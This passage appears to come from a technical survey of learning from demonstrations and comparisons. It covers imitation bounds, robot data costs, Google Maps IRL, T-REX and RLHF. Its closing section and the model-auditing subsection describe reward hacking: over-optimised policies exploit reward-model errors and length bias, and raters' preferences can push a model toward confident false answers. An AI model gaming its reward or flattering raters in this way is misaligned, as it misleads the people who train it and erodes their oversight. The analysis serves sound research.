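For ten unknown numbers and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 corrections, whether the machine performs ten thousand tasks or ten million. They also proved that if the tasks come in the worst possible order, every learner needs at least some multiple of d log(1/ε) corrections.

A machine that can design the tasks needs far fewer demonstrations. Amin and colleagues consider a person who can either stay in a state or move to a reference state worth zero. The machine offers a bonus or a penalty for staying and sees what the person does, which halves the range of possible scores for that state. One demonstration can do this for every state at once, provided it shows what the person would do in each. Seven such demonstrations are enough to find every score to within 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, however many states there are. Real learners can't invent tasks so freely, but choosing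 among existing environments also reduces the number of demonstrations needed, as Villin and colleagues found with their mazes.

These results assume that the person always demonstrates optimal behaviour and notices every costly plan. They also count a whole demonstration as one correction. DAgger has a similar practical problem, because the expert must label every state the learner visits, often while not controlling the vehicle. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, argue that labelling this way is tiring, and that people who can't feel the effect of their steering tend to respond late and then overcorrect.

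In their alternative, a person watches the robot drive and takes over only when necessary. The takeover shows how to recover and indicates that the robot was in a bad position just before. When the person does nothing, that suggests the robot's driving was good enough. From these signals, the robot learns which actions are acceptable rather than exactly what the expert would do everywhere. It learned to avoid collisions from scratch using a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute, not counting the time the person spent watching.

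### What an hour of robot data costs

Complaints about a shortage of data are strongest in robotics. The largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). Most of that text already existed, but nobody had a reason to record the forces and joint angles involved in folding a shirt. The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder describes his field as "science rich and data poor" (*The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*).

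The usual way to get such data is *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely while it records what it sees and does. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

The number of demonstrations needed for a single task can be quite small. In *OpenHLM* (2026), a humanoid robot's results on four tasks improved most between 10 and 20 demonstrations per task and reached roughly 90% at 40. *FOMI* (2026) compares teleoperation with a hand-held device that records a person's movements without a robot, on tasks that involve pressing and rubbing against things. On a harder task in *SuperSuit* (2026), stacking crates, success rose from 0 out of 20 with 10 demonstrations to 8 with 110 and 15 with 410.

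| Task | Demonstrations | Success | Collection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid tasks (*OpenHLM*) | 40 per task | about 90% | 1.5 hours |
| Contact tasks, with the robot (*FOMI*) | 25 per task | 70.5% | 30 minutes |
| Contact tasks, without the robot (*FOMI*) | 50 per task | 59.1% | 28 minutes |
| Contact tasks, without the robot (*FOMI*) | 100 per task | 78.4% | 56 minutes |
| Crate stacking (*SuperSuit*) | 410 | 75% | 31 hours |

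Recording without the robot was more than twice as fast per demonstration, but half an hour of teleoperation produced a better policy than half an hour with the device, perhaps because the teleoperation data came from the robot that would later do the task. A policy trained on 10 teleoperated demonstrations and 400 recorded without the robot succeeded at crate stacking in 13 of 20 trials. Collecting those demonstrations took about 13 hours and required the robot for less than one. The policies for the contact tasks also benefited from earlier training, because the researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a general robot model already trained on a great deal of other data.

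Gaining the last few per cent of reliability can take many more demonstrations. According to *The Curse of Precision* (2026), failure rates in three manipulation tasks fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. If the failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of that number, for example, cutting it from 10% to 1% would take 100 times as many demonstrations. The study also found that the number needed rises exponentially as the required tolerance approaches a limit specific to the task.

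Money matters more when a company wants a robot that can do thousands of things. The newsletter article *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* uses disclosures by the Chinese company AgiBot to estimate that the labour for one hour of recorded robot movement costs between 265 and 2,244 yuan (a yuan is worth roughly 14 US cents). Buyers pay 500 to 1,000 yuan for an hour of this data. Data collectors earn only 21 to 26 yuan an hour, so if their wages were the whole labour cost, even the lowest estimate would mean ten paid hours for each hour of data. The robots are also expensive. A humanoid from Leju, another Chinese company, sold for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025, and buyers who wanted it for data collection accounted for 45% of that product line's revenue.

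Companies are nevertheless collecting data on a large scale. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a Beijing training centre with more than 150 robots has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) reports that its team has collected more than 200,000 hours on over 20,000 tasks, an average of about ten hours per task. At the going rate in China, that much data would sell for 100 to 200 million yuan. The team also found that letting operators control several parts of the robot's body at once, instead of one after another, cut the time per task by 43–53%, so part of the expense comes from poor equipment.

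A cheaper option is to record people doing ordinary work. The essay *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* describes GEN-1, a model that Generalist AI released in April 2026. It learned from roughly 500,000 hours of data from wearable devices, and then needed only about one hour of robot data per task. However, raw footage must be prepared for training, which reduces the saving. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* estimated that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. EconoTimes adds that EgoScale, another project that trained on human video, still needed matched demonstrations by people and robots.

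The operators don't all have to be experts, either. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) tested mixtures of operators on a task called Square. Adding an equal number of demonstrations by worse operators to a set by good ones multiplied the odds of success by between 2.2 and 3.4. A robot that had been succeeding half the time would then succeed between 68% and 77% of the time.

### Millions of demonstrations from ordinary use

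Some activities leave records even when no one plans to use them for training. When people use a navigation app, each trip shows the route they took and, indirectly, the routes they could have taken. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used two weeks of de-identified trips, with 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation, on a road network with about 200 million states.

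At that scale, the difficulty was computation, because maximum entropy IRL evaluates every possible route each time it updates the reward. Barnes and colleagues assumed instead that drivers weigh up all the possibilities for the next ten road segments and after that follow the single best route, which ordinary route-finding software can calculate quickly. This made training 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL and the predictions slightly better. They also divided the world into regions with separate reward models, and merged road segments where the driver has no choice. Training the final model still took 1.4 years of graphics processor time, spread over many processors.

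The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. It matched a driver's route exactly 42.8% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the learned reward, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative improvement was 24.1%. Most of the gain came from having a separate adjustable reward for every road segment, which only a very large dataset can support. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate that is never closed. The model learned from drivers to give that segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the error.

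Inferring a reward also had a practical advantage over cloning here, because one score per road segment works for all destinations, while a cloned policy must specify the right turn at every junction for every possible destination. The company can compute the scores once and use a fast search to find the best route for each request.

Free demonstrations have their own weaknesses. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want, because some recorded routes are poor. The trips also came from people using active navigation, so many drivers presumably saw a suggested route. Those who followed it may have done so more because they trusted the app than because they preferred the road.

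### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate

Experts can't demonstrate a task that nobody knows how to do. But for some of these tasks, a computer can check whether an answer is right, and the check can serve as the reward. In 2022, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices by treating the search as a game. Each move adds one multiplication and subtracts a point from the score, and the game ends when the result is exactly right. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, the best known method needed 49 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found one that needs 47.

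AlphaTensor learned partly from demonstrations that a program made. The program chose random sets of multiplications and worked out which problem each set would solve, so it could produce as many solved examples as needed. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, can similarly provide a reward. It accepts a valid proof of a statement whether or not a person has proved it.

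Vedder describes a similar change in language models. Until about 2024, developers improved these models largely by paying educated people to write examples for the models to imitate. Developers now use most of their training computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems such as mathematics or programming and receives a score for the result. Vedder expects robotics to follow, with robots practising in simulations built from real scenes, because he thinks people can't keep correcting a robot on every new task until it is reliable.

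As in chess, this removes the need for experts by making IRL unnecessary. A simulator can check whether a cup is upright, but it can assess whether a car was considerate to a cyclist only if someone has found a way to score that.

### Learning from people who do the task badly

Many tasks lie between these cases, because people can attempt them but not do them well. Feature matching and cloning can at best reproduce such a person's performance, apart from removing some random errors. In 2019, Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues introduced a method called T-REX that aims higher by using a *ranking* of the demonstrations. It fits a reward function R so that, for any two runs, the probability that the second ranks above the first is

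exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two runs. A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy that earns the most under R.

Suppose a beginner drives three laps of a track at 40, 60 and 80 kilometres an hour, and a spectator ranks the faster laps higher. Ordinary IRL fits a reward that makes the beginner's driving look good, so it may infer that about 60 is ideal. T-REX fits a reward that matches the spectator's ranking, so it infers that faster is better. A machine trained on that reward can then drive at 120, faster than the beginner ever drove.

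Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Atari games and simulated robots, with demonstrations from partly trained programs. It beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, and often scored more than twice as much. It tolerated some errors in the ranking of demonstrations. When the demonstrator was improving with practice, T-REX also worked without a person's judgement, using a ranking that treated later runs as better.

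The three laps in the same example don't show what happens at 200 kilometres an hour, and a reward that simply rises with speed will send the car off the track at the first bend. The method works when the qualities that made some runs better than others are still good beyond the range of the data. It also needs someone who can recognise a better performance, which is usually easier than producing one but gets harder as the work becomes more specialised. Rankings and other comparisons have since replaced many demonstrations in the training of language models.

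### Where the shortage is real

| Kind of task | Source of evidence about the objective | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices that software records, such as routes | Ordinary use | Computation and the quality of the records |
| Physical work that most people can do | Paid operators and wearable devices | The number of different tasks, and high precision |
| Problems with answers that a program can check | The checker | Computation |
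| Work that people do badly but can judge | Ranked attempts | The reliability of the judges |
| Decisions that are rare and hard to judge, such as designing a city | A few experts who may disagree | Demonstrations |

Plain cloning needs many demonstrations for long tasks with continuous actions, and so do robots that have to be very precise or very versatile. It is doubtful that a machine needs many if it shares its features across tasks and can ask for corrections. Some uses of demonstrations need very few. The Minecraft assistant, for instance, relied on a model of human builders made from 18 recordings and got the rest of its experience in simulation. Cost is a serious obstacle when a company has to pay for a robot and an operator, but hardly matters for an app that millions of people already use. The lack of experts is decisive only in the last row of the table, where no checker or competent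 judge can replace them.

The worry about new situations is the best supported of the four, but more demonstrations don't remove it. When Barnes and colleagues tested the reward model from one region on trips in another, its accuracy fell, even though the whole project had 110 million routes to learn from. They interpreted this as a sign that preferences differ between regions. Each model may instead have learned peculiarities of its own road network, just as a reward inferred in one environment can fit the behaviour there and be wrong elsewhere. Trips by the same drivers in both regions would help distinguish these explanations, and a few thousand of them might be more useful than another hundred million from drivers who stayed in one region.

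## Demonstrations and comparisons in training language models

Language models have far more demonstrations to learn from than robots do, because almost any text is a record of someone choosing one word after another. Developers first train a model to predict such text, then to answer questions and follow instructions. For this later stage they can use answers people have written or people's judgements of answers models have written, both of which are evidence about a reward.

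### Writing as a decision problem

A language model produces text one token at a time. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an MDP. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. The transition adds that token to the text, so its outcome is known in advance. The policy is the model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability.

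Known transitions remove one difficulty that IRL faces in robotics, but language has too many states to solve Bellman's equation by listing them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers adjust the model to make those answers more probable. The loss for one answer is

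−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over its tokens. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.09 and a loss of 2.4, and most of the adjustment goes to the third token. This is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, as *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out. The loss takes no account of how much a token matters. The improbable third token might be a harmless synonym or the name that makes the sentence true.

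The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual theoretical reason for inferring a reward instead of cloning the expert, which is that a clone's regret grows quadratically with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues' bound weakens this argument, but the bound is strongest for experts who never act at random, and writers don't always make the same choice because they can phrase the same thing in many ways.

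The experimental evidence is mixed too. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that IRL helped more on datasets with longer answers, as the older argument predicts. They also found that letting the model practise added little accuracy, and they suggest this is because a language model can't take back a token, whereas a robot that drifts off course can learn to steer back. In a small simulated problem, practice raised the success rate by over 11% when the learner could return from a wrong turn, and by much less when it couldn't.

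If the expert is another model, it can score every token that the learner writes. Developers call this on-policy distillation. It works much like DAgger, but without a human expert who can get tired.

### A choice between two answers

Reward modelling starts with a person who reads a prompt x and two answers, and says which is better. Developers train a neural network r(x, y) to score answers so that

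P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and a β of 1. T-REX fits its reward to ranked runs in the same way.

Suppose the network scores one summary 2 and another 1. It then predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e²/(e² + e), or 0.73. If the person does prefer the first, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the person prefers the second, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about 2.7 times as large.

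Every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the probabilities. The scores therefore can't be used to tell whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. This doesn't matter for a model that only has to answer the prompt it is given.

Developers then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that writes high-scoring answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a study from OpenAI, maximised

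r(x, y) − κ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from π₀, which keeps its answers close to those that the reward model saw in training. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/κ). With a small κ, modest differences in score can outweigh what the model learned from demonstrations.

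### Why developers turned to comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues worked with 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its poster. They fine-tuned models on these summaries, collected 64,832 comparisons from paid labellers, and trained a reward model and then a policy. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only with supervised fine-tuning. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, it was about 70%, or about 65% after correcting for summary length.

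A model that only imitated the posters would have been unlikely to write better summaries than they did. Labellers gave the larger comparison-trained model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 23% for the posters' summaries and 20% for those of a fine-tuned model of the same size. The comparison-trained model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model fine-tuned on news summaries, although it had never trained on news. The practitioners' report *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues more generally that imitation cannot teach a model to do what people can judge but not demonstrate.

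The other common argument for comparisons, that judging takes less effort than writing, is plausible, but the summarisation study didn't test it. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues considered it too expensive to spend as long collecting careful written summaries. Their models therefore beat summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free. The same number of hours of skilled writing might have narrowed the gap.

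Training on comparisons still relied on demonstrations, because the policy started from a model that had already learned to summarise by imitation. *What Broke & Why* describes the same order for a search agent, which needed fine-tuning on examples before it produced anything well-formed enough to grade.

### Pushes, commands and off switches

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single account of demonstrations, comparisons and many other kinds of feedback. They treat each as a choice c from a set of options C. A *grounding function* ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, since a reward function can score a route but not a sentence or a shove. The person is Boltzmann-rational:

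P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β E[r(ψ(c))])

The average covers options that could stand for several behaviours. The table gives some of their examples.

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | That route |
| Compares two routes | The two routes | That route |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned movement, bent smoothly to fit the push |
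| Gives a command | Everything they could have said | An even mixture of the behaviours that fit the words |
| Switches the robot off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward they could have written | What the robot would do under that reward |

Suppose a robot thinks its planned route is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to its owner, while stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, the owner would switch it off with probability 0.12 if the route were worth 2 and 0.88 if it were worth −2. After the owner switches it off, the robot should therefore raise its probability that the route is worth −2 from 0.5 to 0.88, and it can use this estimate in later decisions.

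Under the same account, developers gave up information by moving from demonstrations to comparisons. A demonstration is a choice over every alternative, so it can rule out many rewards at once. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, two routes reach the goal, so comparing them reveals nothing about the goal's value, while a demonstration rules out rewards that make the goal bad. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so all 64,832 choices in the summarisation study carry at most about eight kilobytes. A written summary contains many more bits than a choice does, though many of them concern wording that doesn't matter.

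However, comparisons are much easier to compute with, because the formula's denominator has only two terms for a comparison, while for a demonstration it has a term for every text the writer could have produced.

Researchers also know which options a labeller chose between, whereas they have to guess the options behind a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. The summarisation study contains an example, although its authors didn't describe it in these terms. Researchers often use the "highlights" on news sites as reference summaries of the articles. Labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its highlights, so the researchers examined 20 cases where this preference was strong. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had already seen the headline. A system that treated the highlights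 as expert summaries might infer that the experts thought the key point was unimportant.

### Inferring a reward from written answers

Several groups have tried to get more out of written answers by inferring a reward from them. Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn, the method that represents the reward through Q-values. Their loss for each token is

−log π(a | s) + λ (log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′))²

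where v is the estimated value of the text so far. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, which is all that remains if λ is zero. The bracket is the reward that the soft Bellman equation implies for the token, up to scale, so the second term discourages large rewards. It also links each token to the value of the text that follows.

They tested this on T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The tasks were summarising, school mathematics and English-to-German translation. The gains over plain fine-tuning were mostly small. With PaLM 2, the new method did better on all three tasks at its best settings, but plain fine-tuning did as well in part of the lower-accuracy range. The T5 models' answers also varied more, which was a clearer benefit. Each training step took 4% longer on the smallest T5 model and 31% longer on the largest.

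The inferred rewards were informative for only some tasks. Their rank correlation with the standard measure of quality was 0.64 for one summarising task, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. Mathematics answers are judged only on the final number, and a reward spread over every token poorly predicts whether that number is right.

A classifier that compares human answers with a model's answers may learn to detect who wrote them rather than which are good. According to Wiliński and colleagues, Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar tried to avoid this in 2024 by comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning, so that both sets came from a model. They then used the frozen classifier to pick the best of several answers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem by inserting errors into the expert's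 reasoning, which gives the classifier bad examples in the expert's style. Sun and van der Schaar survey the wider field in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

The largest gains have come on tasks that need reasoning. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but most written answers show only the result, so fine-tuning on them gives the model no reasoning to copy. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained Qwen2.5 models on such answers without a program to check the results. A single model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers a question. The critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns reward for picking correctly, and the policy earns reward when the critic picks its answer instead,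 with partial credit for ties.

The policy can use any reasoning that leads to expert-like answers. In the number game Countdown, the trained model learned to try a combination, notice that the result was too high and start again. So a model can recover from some mistakes by writing a correction after them. The trained model's accuracy rose from 33% to 61% as the limit on reasoning rose from 256 to 4,096 tokens, while a model trained with plain fine-tuning stayed at about 41%.

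The table compares plain fine-tuning with training on an inferred reward. The last column shows the result when the reward came from a program that checks answers.

| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Inferred reward | Checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU score (Wulfmeier and colleagues) | 32.3 | 34.5 | – |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
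| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion parameters (Cai and colleagues) | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |
| Wins over the original model, 4,000 demonstrations (Wiliński and colleagues) | 79.0% | 72.1% | – |
| Wins over the original model, 500 demonstrations (Wiliński and colleagues) | 57.9% | 64.6% | – |

BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and the score of 34.5 is for the setting that did best on separate development data. In the mathematics test, fine-tuning on answers lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 44.2% to 42.3%. A better baseline, which rewarded reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable, reached 49.3%.

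These methods can be sensitive to how they are set up. When Cai and colleagues gave the critic one answer at a time instead of a pair, the smallest model's mathematics score fell from 41.3% to 36.9%, close to the 35.7% from plain fine-tuning. Wulfmeier and colleagues had trouble with GAIL, partly because a language model controls the length of its answers. If the classifier's rewards are negative, the model can get the most reward by ending its answer at once, and if they are positive, by writing until it reaches the length limit.

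In Wiliński and colleagues' main test, plain fine-tuning beat the inferred reward with 4,000 demonstrations and lost only with 500. Using both in turn worked best. With a Gemma model, the two were practically equal, at 50.1% for fine-tuning and 51.7% for the inferred reward. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, so these tests don't show how the methods would compare on people's writing.

Results from 2026 have narrowed the gap with training that uses checking programs. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with a separate judge that receives only the final answer and estimates the probability that it came from the reference set. On four-digit multiplication, this matched training with a checker. On a Countdown task in code, where plain fine-tuning reached about 45%, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge gave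 better results than training with the checker. However, that run lasted longer than the checker runs, and a judge of that size already contains a good deal of information about arithmetic and code beyond what the reference answers provide.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, returned to a method closer to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. They rewarded answers whose features, taken from a language model's internal activity, matched those of the demonstrations. Their method beat plain fine-tuning on coding and translation and performed as well as training with a checker. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) argues that self-play fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour demonstrations over its own earlier answers, belongs to the same family as GAIL.

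Nearly all of these methods reward a model for resembling the expert, so a critic trained to recognise the expert's answers may give a better answer a lower score because it looks different. This hardly matters in arithmetic, where no answer is better than a correct one. It matters more in Bou and colleagues' other main test, writing abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. Scientists found their model's abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts by leading commercial models. But an abstract can pass for a real one without describing a good project, and nothing in the method rewards the model for improving on the grants it learned from.

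### Inferring a trained model's objective

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models, treating a trained model as the expert and inferring its reward from its behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used a known reward to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then tried to recover the reward by fitting a function that scored the trained models' non-toxic outputs above the original models' toxic ones. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. In a simpler test, where the model completed a sentence with an adjective, the recovered and true rewards had a rank correlation of 0.40.

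These figures measure how well the recovered rewards recognise toxic text, not how well they predict what the model will write. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the true one, whereas a faithful copy would have repeated the true reward's mistakes. The higher accuracy probably arose because the researchers chose the training pairs by toxicity, so the recovered rewards reflect that selection as well as the model's behaviour. Someone auditing a model for an unknown objective wouldn't know what to select for.

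The usual ambiguity applies here too. If a model is the best policy for some reward with the penalty described earlier, then rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y) = κ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Anyone with access to both models can compute the right-hand side, apart from κ and the constants. But the result explains any behaviour, good or bad, and only restates how training changed the probabilities. *IR³* (2026) raises a similar objection to the reward implicit in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. *IR³* instead fits a separate reward network to the trained model's behaviour and searches that network for features that correspond to exploiting flaws in the training reward.

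*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian IRL to keep a distribution over the objectives a model might have. The distribution narrows over several rounds of evidence, and the method flags prompts too unlike the data for the inferred objective to be trusted. Training with the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true one. This is good evidence that the inferred reward works on that task, but weaker evidence that it matches the model's objective elsewhere.

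### Misled raters and heavy optimisation

The Boltzmann formula treats a rater's mistakes as random, and random mistakes average out. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most labellers share, however. In an earlier project, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. To avoid repeating this, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and had them write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post it summarized. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

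This method worked for summaries of short posts, which a researcher can check in a minute. It is harder to apply when nobody on the project can tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a cautious true one. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the false answer log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher, and more comparisons will make the estimate of this gap more precise without correcting it. With κ at 0.05, the value in the main summarisation runs, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds of the false answer over the true one by e^17, or more than 20 million. Real training moves towards this optimum but probably stops well short of it.

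Optimisation can also expose errors in the reward model that the raters didn't make. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually, the summaries the model scored higher were the ones people liked less. Their final reward models were still biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the new version about 65% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges.

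Rewards inferred from demonstrations have the same weakness. For example, the frozen classifier came to favour very long answers. For rewards learned from comparisons, the equivalent of refitting that classifier is to collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Stiennon and colleagues did this several times, but each round takes additional labelling time.

Language models now do much of the judging, which makes it cheaper but doesn't remove the problem. GPT-5 judged the poems in Cai and colleagues' test. Wiliński and colleagues used a Gemini model to judge answers, and they acknowledge that some of the improvement they measured may reflect that model's preferences in style or length. Cai and colleagues' results in Countdown and mathematics are stronger evidence because a program checked those answers.
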